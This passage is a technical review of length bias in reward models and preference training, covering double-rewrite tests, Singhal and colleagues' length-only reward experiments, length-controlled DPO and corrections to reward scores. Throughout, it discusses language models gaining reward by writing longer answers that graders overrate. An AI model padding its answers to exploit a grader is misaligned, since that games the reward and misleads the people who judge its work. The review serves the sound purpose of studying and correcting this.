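| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The four newer models show almost no link between length and reward on the maths problems and only a weak one on the open-ended prompts, where one model gives slightly higher rewards to shorter answers. This is a single test with answers from one small model. Still, about two-thirds of the correlation disappears when only answers to the same prompt are compared, which is the comparison that matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns what to write for a given prompt.

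### Rewriting an answer twice

Even among answers to the same prompt, a correlation between length and score doesn't show that length raises the score, because the longer answer may also be better. Reber and colleagues therefore have a language model rewrite each answer to produce a second version for comparison. To test length, one can ask GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, then compare the two scores. But GPT-4o also makes other changes, such as nearly always correcting spelling mistakes, so the comparison mixes the effect of length with the effect of better spelling.

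The solution is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o makes a short answer longer, then shortens the result, and the reward model compares these two rewrites without using the original. Since GPT-4o has corrected the spelling in both, the corrections don't affect the difference between them.

The researchers checked this with a feature that should have no effect: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They scrambled the letters in 30% of the words, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. One review that opened "It wsa great to see" scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Judged by this rewrite alone, starting with a vowel would seem to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o put the "It was" back, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no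 effect. Across all the reviews, the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more misspellings, while the other two methods became less accurate.

They ran a similar check on length, using a classifier that scores only whether a review is positive instead of a reward model. They selected reviews so that length was increasingly correlated with positivity. As the correlation grew, so did the naive estimate of length's effect, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

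The proof that the method works assumes that GPT-4o's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of the feature. Both assumptions are plausible for spelling. The first is doubtful for length, because GPT-4o has to choose what to add when it lengthens a text and what to drop when it shortens one. The method therefore measures the effect of length as GPT-4o adds it, and the added text may be padding, useful detail or some of each. Reber and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a different instruction to the rewriter changes the feature being tested.

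Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several of the best reward models of 2024. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than the naive estimate, and they suggest that the "length bias" others had reported may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. This seriously challenges the earlier evidence, but even a small bonus for length can change what a model writes after reinforcement learning. They note that their method doesn't show how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the language model trained with it.

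### People like the lists but not the padding

We can tell that a grader rewards a feature too much only if we know how much people value that feature in the same answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to compare models with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. The study used 100 questions for each feature. For length and structure, these were single-sentence questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena.

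GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken it. Three people compared the two rewritten versions and chose one or declared a tie, and the majority decided. Paid online raters did this for every feature except vagueness. Those questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged the answers. The team gave the same pairs to four open reward models and to three judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

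They defined two measures. For pair *i*, let Δ*s*ᵢ be the score of the version with the stronger feature minus the score of the other, and let *h*ᵢ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the stronger feature and 0 if they did not. The indicator **1**[·] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbf{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|.$$

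Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version in which the feature is stronger. Miscalibration is the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as the raters and still disagree with them often. For example, if the model and the raters each prefer the longer version in 50 of 100 pairs, but none of those pairs overlap, they disagree on all 100.

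Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%. Length and structure gave very different results.

The reward models preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people did so about equally often. Miscalibration, the rate at which models and people disagreed, was low. The paper gives it as about 15% in one part and 12.6% in another. Much of this agreement is expected when both groups usually choose the structured version. Two graders who each picked it in 89.5% of pairs, independently of each other, would disagree only about 19% of the time. The low rate therefore doesn't show that people and reward models make the same exceptions.

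The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people only 33.7%. In LMSYS-Arena, however, the winning answers were 20% longer than the losing ones. These results are compatible because longer answers in ordinary data often contain more, whereas here GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen the text and change nothing else. People seem to like what longer answers usually contain, but not length for its own sake.

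With 100 questions, 60.1% is just above what a grader with no preference might produce by chance. The 26-point gap between models and people is much stronger evidence, so the data better support the claim that reward models are too tolerant of padding than the claim that they strongly prefer it.

The human votes on length were also close. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a three-to-none vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. The score of 71.9% for length implies that raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, fewer than the one in four expected from random votes. The score of 80.7% for structure implies that they were unanimous on about two in five. The overall human preference for shorter versions is clear enough, but the majority on any one pair could easily have gone the other way, and this noise adds to the measured disagreement.

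The paper's example of a longer answer also contains more than padding. The short version is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The longer one adds jogging, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, but it also turns stronger muscles into "muscular fortification". If many of the pairs were like this, the raters may have disliked the stilted prose more than the length.

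The appendix prints the same instruction for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error. If that instruction had been used, both versions would have remained structured, and it would be hard to explain why people and models so regularly preferred one of them.

### Where the reward models got it

All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels can therefore gain accuracy by scoring lists higher.

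The figures of 65.5% and 89.5% come from different kinds of pairs, so the gap between them doesn't show that training strengthened the preference for lists. In the training data the answers also differ in content, which often outweighs the layout. In the rewritten pairs little else differs, so even a mild preference for lists will determine the choice in nearly all of them. People chose the list in those pairs about as often as the models did.

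The average over all five features is clearer evidence of exaggeration. On the rewritten pairs, the strength of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so on average people slightly disliked these features while the reward models favoured them.

The researchers next tried to correct the reward models by training them further on altered data. They looked for pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary examples. The new pairs make the feature more common among rejected answers, but they don't show that it makes an answer worse, because the altered answers had already been rejected without it.

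Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by 23 and 17 points. For length it fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so there may have been no improvement. The reward models chose the longer version less often, by about 15 points, but they didn't clearly get better at matching people's choices.

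For structure, miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That increase is also within the margin of error, but it is expected. Before this training, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did, so training them to favor lists less could only move them away from human judgment.

Padding and lists therefore seem to have different origins. A reward model that matched human preferences more closely would reward padding less but would still reward lists. Lists could still be a grader artifact, because people are graders too, but they would not come from an error in the reward model.

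The raters' preference also doesn't show that lists serve readers better. The raters had three or four minutes to compare answers to somebody else's question and justify their choice in writing. Lists make that job easier because raters can check at a glance what each answer covers. Someone who wants to know why humans crave sugar isn't comparing two answers and may prefer a short paragraph.

### When extra length is worth having

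Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects a grader mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as its conditional entropy given the question, which is roughly how hard the answer's words are to predict once the question is known.

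The researchers tested this on the 805 AlpacaEval instructions, with GPT-4 writing and judging the answers. When they pasted an answer three times in a row, it lost to the single copy more often than it won. The repetition added no information and made the answer less coherent. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But when the researchers asked for detail, the answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones.

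The experiment rules out the possibility that GPT-4 simply counts words when judging answers, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 rewards only useful information. The detailed answers were both longer and more informative, and Hu and colleagues found that information mass rose steadily with word count, so the comparison can't separate the two. Entropy also measures unpredictability rather than usefulness, and even an unnecessary caveat contains words that are hard to predict. Finally, a judge could mistake an assistant's usual padding for substance more easily than it could an answer pasted three times.

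Hu and colleagues give an example where this may have happened. The task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words on context, language and potential harm, whereas people preferred a much shorter one.

There is also evidence that graders can give length too little weight. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on methods for training reward models to ignore length. Two of these methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer answer. A reward model without a length bias would therefore still favour the longer answer on some prompts.

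If reward models scored answers on how informative they are, scores should rise quickly over the first few sentences and more slowly after that, because the most important points usually come early. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that scores from a reward model with no correction for length rose with length at first but flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens. This is consistent with later words adding less information, but not with a reward model that adds the same bonus for every token.

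If the reward levels off at about 100 tokens, however, it is hard to explain why Qwen3-8B's answers, already over 1,000 tokens long, doubled in length during training. The reward models were probably different, and a nearly flat curve may still rise slightly. An average over many prompts can also hide a preference for longer answers within each prompt. If the prompts with the longest answers receive low scores, the overall curve will look flat even though the longer of two answers to the same prompt still tends to score higher. Even a small difference would lead reinforcement learning to produce longer answers, as long as the added length did not lower the score in other ways.

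## How much of the gain from preference training is length

When training makes a model's answers longer, its win rate usually rises. The longer answers may win because they are better or because graders favour length. OpenAI researchers tried to separate these explanations in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, following the same steps OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. People preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, but the model had also learned to write longer summaries, within a limit of 48 tokens.

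To estimate how much the length had helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons. It predicts the winner from the identity of the two systems and the ratio of their summaries' lengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \gamma \log(\ell_A/\ell_B)\big).$$

Here *q* is the quality of a system, ℓ the length of its summary and γ the effect of length. When both summaries are equally long, the last term is zero, and the formula gives the expected win rate at equal length. With this correction, the larger model's win rate fell from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only with SFT.

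That third may include some real improvement. Under a 48-token limit, a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the trained models improved most on coverage. The regression removes the benefit of the extra coverage along with any reward for empty words.

The reward model already showed signs of a length bias. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries, then had others compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made the summary longer, people preferred it 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time. In another test, the researchers used a post's title as its summary and compared it with the same title printed twice. The larger reward model scored the single title higher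 only 58% of the time.

### How reward models came to score by length

Singhal and colleagues used three public preference datasets to study longer answers. They started with 7-billion-parameter models from Meta's first Llama series that had already undergone SFT. They trained a reward model on each dataset and then ran PPO. To save memory, they used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

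| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels | Pairs | Longer answer preferred | Correlation of score and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to general questions | Human raters | 19,600 | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Technical questions from Stack Exchange | Upvotes | 100,000 | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Conversations | Prompts that asked a model for a good or a bad answer | 40,000 | 63.1% | 0.67 |

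The correlations between length and reward come from sets of eight answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain them. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer matches the label only slightly more often than a coin toss, yet length accounts for roughly half the variation in the reward model's scores. Strong correlations were apparently common in 2023. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), published in the same month as Singhal and colleagues' paper, reports one in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Lamparth and colleagues found much weaker correlations in newer reward models.

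Singhal and colleagues examined the training process to find out how a slight imbalance in the labels leads to such a strong correlation in the scores. They trained each reward model for five epochs (passes through the data). For every pair, they recorded how far the preferred answer's score was above the rejected answer's and averaged this margin over all epochs but the first. Most margins were close to zero, so the reward model had learned little from most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs with a large positive margin and the shorter one in pairs with a large negative margin, where the reward model was confidently wrong.

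The researchers suspect that a small set of easy pairs dominates training. Human judgments of long answers are noisy and hard to predict, whereas length is easy to detect and slightly helpful, so the reward model learns length first. The margins fit this explanation but don't prove it, because any reward model that relies on length would be most confident where the lengths differ most. Training reward models from a larger model, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, raised accuracy only marginally.

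### Splitting the gain in reward

PPO raised the average reward on all three datasets and also made the answers longer. To find out how much of the gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within a bucket, all answers have nearly the same length, so a higher score after training must come from something else. The average of these within-bucket gains is the *non-length reward gain*:

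$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\big),$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bucket *b* from both models together, *N* is the total number of answers, and the two other terms are the bucket's average reward after and before training.

This invented example has only two buckets, short and long. Before training, a model writes 80 short answers that each score 0 and 20 long ones that each score 1, so its average is 0.20. After training, it writes 20 short answers that each score 0.1 and 80 long ones that each score 1.1, so its average is 0.90. Of the 0.70 gain, only 0.10 is the non-length gain, because short and long answers each improved by 0.1. The other 0.60 comes from writing long answers more often.

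The real results differed considerably between datasets:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, partly because the model's answers there were already close to the maximum length before PPO.

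The exact shares are uncertain. Average rewards elsewhere in the paper imply total gains of 0.70, 0.69 and 1.10. On WebGPT and Stack, PPO also lengthened the answers so much that few buckets contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the trained models closer to their starting points. In that test, 15% of the gain on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD was not due to length.

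The method also counts as an effect of length any improvement that usually comes with longer answers, as two examples from the paper's appendix show. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the WebGPT model at first gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO it wrote seven sentences, padding the answer with discomfort, safety concerns and medical conditions, and ended by calling it mostly a matter of choice. Another question asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet could separate. Before PPO, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and explained the choice at length. The calculation treats the two changes alike because both answers moved from a short length bucket to a much longer one.

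### A reward for length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and ran PPO with a formula that scores only the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The target *L* was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly *L* tokens scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The score depends only on length, so nonsense of the right length would also score 1.

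For comparison, they also had the SFT model, without preference training, write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. Simulated judges then compared each system's answers to 500 prompts with ordinary SFT answers. In this table, a 50% win rate means no improvement over SFT.

| System | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| RLHF with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
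| RLHF with the length formula | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

With 500 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by about four percentage points either way. The judges' comparisons therefore show no clear difference between the length formula and the trained reward model on any of the three datasets.

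Training on the length formula must have changed something about the answers besides their length. In the WebGPT column, the model trained this way added only 18 tokens to the average answer and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight SFT answers added 41 tokens and won 48%. On RLCD, the trained model added 98 tokens and won 64%, while the longest SFT answer added 117 and won 52%. If the judges had simply counted tokens, the longest SFT answers would have done better. These figures don't fit the common summary of this result, that the gain from RLHF is only length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) still cites the result as the cleanest precedent for a gain in quality that turns out to be mostly a gain in length.

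Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible. A model can satisfy the length formula by repeating itself, but the SFT model would rarely have written such text, so the penalty for it is large. Writing more descriptive answers may then be the way to reach the target length with the smallest penalty. The runs without the penalty support this idea. On WebGPT and RLCD, they produced much longer answers, which won little more than half the time.

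The longest-of-eight baseline may also be unusually weak. When a model writes eight answers to one question, the longest may be the one in which it rambled or missed a natural place to stop, whereas PPO changes what the model typically writes. PPO can also make the model's choice of words less random, which might improve answers regardless of what the reward favors. The experiment doesn't test either possibility.

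On Stack, length alone could account for the whole gain in win rate, since picking the longest answer won 57% of comparisons, about as many as either kind of RLHF. Yet Stack is also where more than half of the gain in reward came from something other than length. Whatever else the reward model had learned to score there didn't help the trained model win more comparisons.

A reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons was no more useful than a formula that counts tokens. The results are therefore better evidence of how little these reward models contributed than of what RLHF can achieve.

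The judges come from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulates human raters by prompting several OpenAI models, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these judges may favour longer answers. In *AlpacaFarm*'s own experiments, answers also became much longer after PPO, and people preferred them. But the answers still contained invented facts, and the researchers weren't sure that training had made them any more faithful or knowledgeable.

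### Which part of training adds the length

Earlier researchers had attributed the growth in length to PPO, so Singhal and colleagues first tried changing PPO. They strengthened the KL penalty, excluded answers above a certain length from training, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, and rescaled rewards using their recent average and spread. The length penalty failed on two datasets because the reward stopped rising.

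On WebGPT the other changes worked fairly well. Rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF had added 130 tokens to the average answer, and about 100 of them made no measurable difference to the judges. On Stack and RLCD, similar changes produced answers that won only 41% to 46% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. On every dataset, answers were still longer than before training, and length still accounted for a similar share of the gain in reward.

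Next, they changed the reward model. One method balanced the preference data by length. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs in which the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer and 2,000 in which it is 20 tokens shorter. Dropping 1,000 of the 3,000 removes the longer answer's advantage at that difference. The researchers did this for every difference, in steps of ten tokens. Another method added pairs in which an answer to the prompt is preferred to an answer to some other prompt, which trains the reward model to favor relevant answers. A third kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, about half the total.

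The results on Stack are below. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the reward model's ranking matches the label, and win rates are against ordinary RLHF.

| Preference data | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens per answer after RLHF | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Balanced by length | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Mismatched answers added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
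| Low-confidence pairs only | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |

With balanced data, answers became shorter than they had been before training (203 tokens), and the judges preferred them to the longer ones from ordinary RLHF. The researchers changed only the reward model's data, so this is good evidence that the reward model's bias made answers grow longer under ordinary RLHF. The judges' preference is also more convincing than a preference for longer answers would be, because their own length bias should have worked against the shorter ones.

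The 57% win rate may still overstate the improvement. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, and the ordinary RLHF model averaged 257, so nearly all of its answers must have reached the limit. At least two of the three answers from it that the paper prints stop mid-sentence. The judges may have preferred the shorter answers partly because they were complete.

This problem hardly affects the run with mismatched answers, since those answers were as long as the ordinary ones and won 58% of the time. A better reward model thus produced better answers at the same length. This is also evidence against the claim that RLHF can improve nothing but length.

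Neither method worked on every dataset. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data matched only 52.6% of the labels, barely better than chance, and the paper reports no RLHF run with it. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62. RLHF with the balanced reward model produced shorter answers than ordinary RLHF, at 82 tokens against 94, but they won only 44% of the time. The helpful answers in RLCD may differ from the unhelpful ones in ways that usually go with length, such as detail, so a reward model trained on balanced lengths may still score long answers higher.

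An experiment in the appendix suggests that PPO doesn't lengthen answers by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where a brief refusal is often the safest answer. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO hadn't made the answers longer by the end of training. The outputs did eventually start to look strange, so this reward model had its own weaknesses.

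### The same growth in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, but answers still get longer. When Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on their datasets, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found a larger effect. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Training with DPO on these differences of three or four tokens made the model's answers about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost any in the data.

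To explain this, Park and colleagues used the fact that a model trained with DPO implicitly defines a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

An answer has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the starting model. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears when answers fall outside the range of the training data.

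But part of that correlation is built into the formula. The logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. When a model samples its own text, each token is on average at least as probable under that model as under the one it started from, so the sum tends to grow with the length of the answer. This would happen even if training had nothing to do with length. The answers did double in length, but the 30% to 46% is not a reliable measure of why.

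Their remedy is to add a term for length inside DPO. Ordinary DPO takes the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer and adjusts the model to increase the difference. Park and colleagues add α times the difference in length:

$$z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and |*y*| the number of tokens. A pair affects training in proportion to σ(−*z*). Let α be 0.01. At the start of training both implicit rewards are zero, so if the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, *z* is 0.5 and the pair gets a weight of 0.38. If the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Without the extra term, both pairs would have a weight of 0.5. The model therefore learns more from cases in which the shorter answer won.

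With this change, answers were only slightly longer than those of the SFT model, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was about the same as for ordinary DPO. Raising β in ordinary DPO also keeps answers short, because it holds the model close to its starting point, but it prevents other improvements too. At the same average length, the runs with the length term and a low β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than the run with a high β.

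The two methods also improved at different times. Ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate in the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were almost twice as long as before training. After that, only the length and the distance from the starting model kept growing. With the length term, the win rate rose steadily over two epochs and ended higher, with answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's length bias and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. They tested only one small model, so it isn't clear whether larger ones do the same.

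### Training on long examples

Lengthening answers doesn't require preference training. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 example answers written by an OpenAI model. They used these for SFT on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, then compared the result with a model trained on LIMA, 1,000 examples that other researchers had chosen by hand for quality. With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on long answers won 46.3% of comparisons, lost 28.3% and tied the rest.

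Length doesn't explain that result, even though it looks like another length bias in the judge. LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the ones from Alpaca, and the two trained models wrote answers of similar length.

To match lengths in other comparisons, Zhao and colleagues also forced models trained on all of Alpaca, or on 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had rated highly, to write at least 150 tokens. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest examples. In a separate study, people compared this model with the one trained on all of Alpaca after being told to ignore length. They preferred the model trained on the longest examples in 71% of 425 judgments, although they may not have been able to ignore length completely.

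The longer examples therefore seem to have provided something useful besides length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that longer examples contain more information and force the model to learn a style instead of memorising answers. After an early stage of training, the model's answers became shorter while its win rate rose.

Style mattered more than length on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The researchers had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite each of the 1,000 examples, using a prompt that suggested adjusting the detail or adding bullet points. A model trained on the rewritten examples wrote slightly shorter answers, but its win rate almost doubled, from 3.16% to 6.00%. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on about 3 million preference pairs, scored 4.96%. Letting the researchers' best version write longer answers increased their average length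 by more than a third but didn't improve its win rate. GPT-3.5 may have improved the content of the examples as well as their style, so the gain from rewriting can't be attributed to bullets alone.

These results weaken the case that preference training accounts for every difference between a preference-trained model and its base version. Training on a thousand well-presented examples can produce much of what a judge likes, including long answers, before any grader compares answers. Length and quality can also be correlated in such data, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

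### Newer and larger models

Singhal and colleagues used a model from early 2023 whose answers averaged between 59 and 203 tokens before RLHF. Adding 40 tokens to a 59-token answer can easily make it more informative. Current models start from much longer answers, so additional length would probably help them less.

The closest recent test, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, supports this. It trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, against a modern reward model. One run used ordinary reinforcement learning, and another reduced the reward for answers that were long compared with others to the same prompt. The paper tested the models on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts where a judge model scores the answers.

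| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Ordinary training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Training with length control | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Ordinary training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Training with length control | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

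With length control, the larger model kept its entire gain on Arena-Hard, and its average answer grew by only seven tokens. The smaller model also kept its gain there, and its average answer grew by about 240 tokens instead of more than 1,200. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training made the smaller model's answers nearly three times as long and lowered its score below its starting point. Almost none of the improvement in this setting therefore depended on the extra length.

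The answers doubled in length even though the reward model was apparently one of those in which Lamparth and colleagues found only a weak preference for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. That preference may be stronger for answers written by Qwen3 than for those from the small Llama model they used. Singhal and colleagues tested a reward for length alone, but nobody trained Qwen3 on one, so we don't know how much of the gain it would have reproduced.

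Other recent work shows that answers still commonly grow longer during preference training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that answers approached the maximum length under PPO, and also under a variant that combined several reward models. A strict limit on drift from the starting model kept them shorter. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that longer answers won in a large share of its unfiltered preference data. Controlling for length during DPO made answers substantially shorter. The developers accepted some loss of performance in exchange, but found that the more concise model was a better starting point for later reinforcement learning. The loss suggests that some of the removed length had been useful, at least for benchmark performance.

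Longer answers can also come with higher scores on tests that correct for length. *GIFT* (2025) compared a new training algorithm with a standard one on Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The new algorithm produced longer answers, averaging 4,291 tokens against 2,203 for the smaller model and 3,327 against 2,369 for the larger. Its length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval were also higher, at 48.8% against 35.3% for the smaller model and 61.4% against 53.1% for the larger. The algorithms differ in more than answer length, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra text helped, and the correction may be imperfect. Still, longer answers alone don't show that a model's improvement is superficial.

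The share of the gain due to length therefore depends on the reward model, the length of the answers before training and the judge. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, length accounted for between about half and nearly all of the gain in reward, while the Qwen3 models could improve almost as much without writing longer answers. The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* adds that the evidence comes entirely from chat models trained with RLHF, and that nobody has tested whether length also inflates the scores of models that work with images. No developer appears to have published a comparable breakdown for a frontier model, so the share for systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is unknown.

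## What happens when the reward for length is removed

If assistants write long answers because the reward model favours length, removing that preference should make the answers shorter. Researchers have tried many ways to remove it, usually to build better reward models rather than to explain why answers are long, but their experiments still test this explanation. The more informative experiments train a language model with the corrected reward model and measure what it writes. Many papers report only the reward model's scores, which show whether the correction worked as designed but not how a language model trained on those scores would write.

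The crudest correction subtracts a fixed number of points per token or character. It often works, but reward models use different scales, so a penalty that barely affects one model's scores may overwhelm another's. Later methods first estimate how much of a score comes from length, then remove that part.

### Correcting the score

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave a reward model two output layers instead of one. Both layers take the same internal representation of an answer as input, and the sum of their scores is trained to fit the preference labels. An extra training term rewards correlation with length in the first score and penalizes it in the second. They then discarded the first layer and trained the language model on the second score. They reported that the method nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. But the extra term measures only linear correlation,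 so a bias that rises steeply with length and then levels off could partly remain in the second score.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* allows for a curved relationship between answer length and reward. The researchers first train an ordinary reward model without correcting its length bias. Next they train a small network to predict the reward model's score from the number of tokens in the answer alone, so its predictions trace the part of the score that follows length. Finally, they continue training the reward model to fit the preference labels while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so the network can track any length bias that remains.

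The researchers tested the correction on Anthropic's dialogue data. Before the correction, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B matched 80.7% of the labels when people preferred the longer answer, but only 56.9% when they preferred the shorter one. Afterward, the figures were 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The reward model had apparently been using length as a shortcut, which raised its accuracy on the 58% of test pairs in which people preferred the longer answer and lowered it on the rest.

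To see how the correction affects trained models, the researchers had each reward model relabel the same 8,000 pairs of answers, then ran DPO on the relabeled pairs. The win rates are against the SFT model and include AlpacaEval's correction for length.

| Reward model that chose the labels | Qwen2.5-7B, tokens | Win rate | Gemma 2 9B, tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
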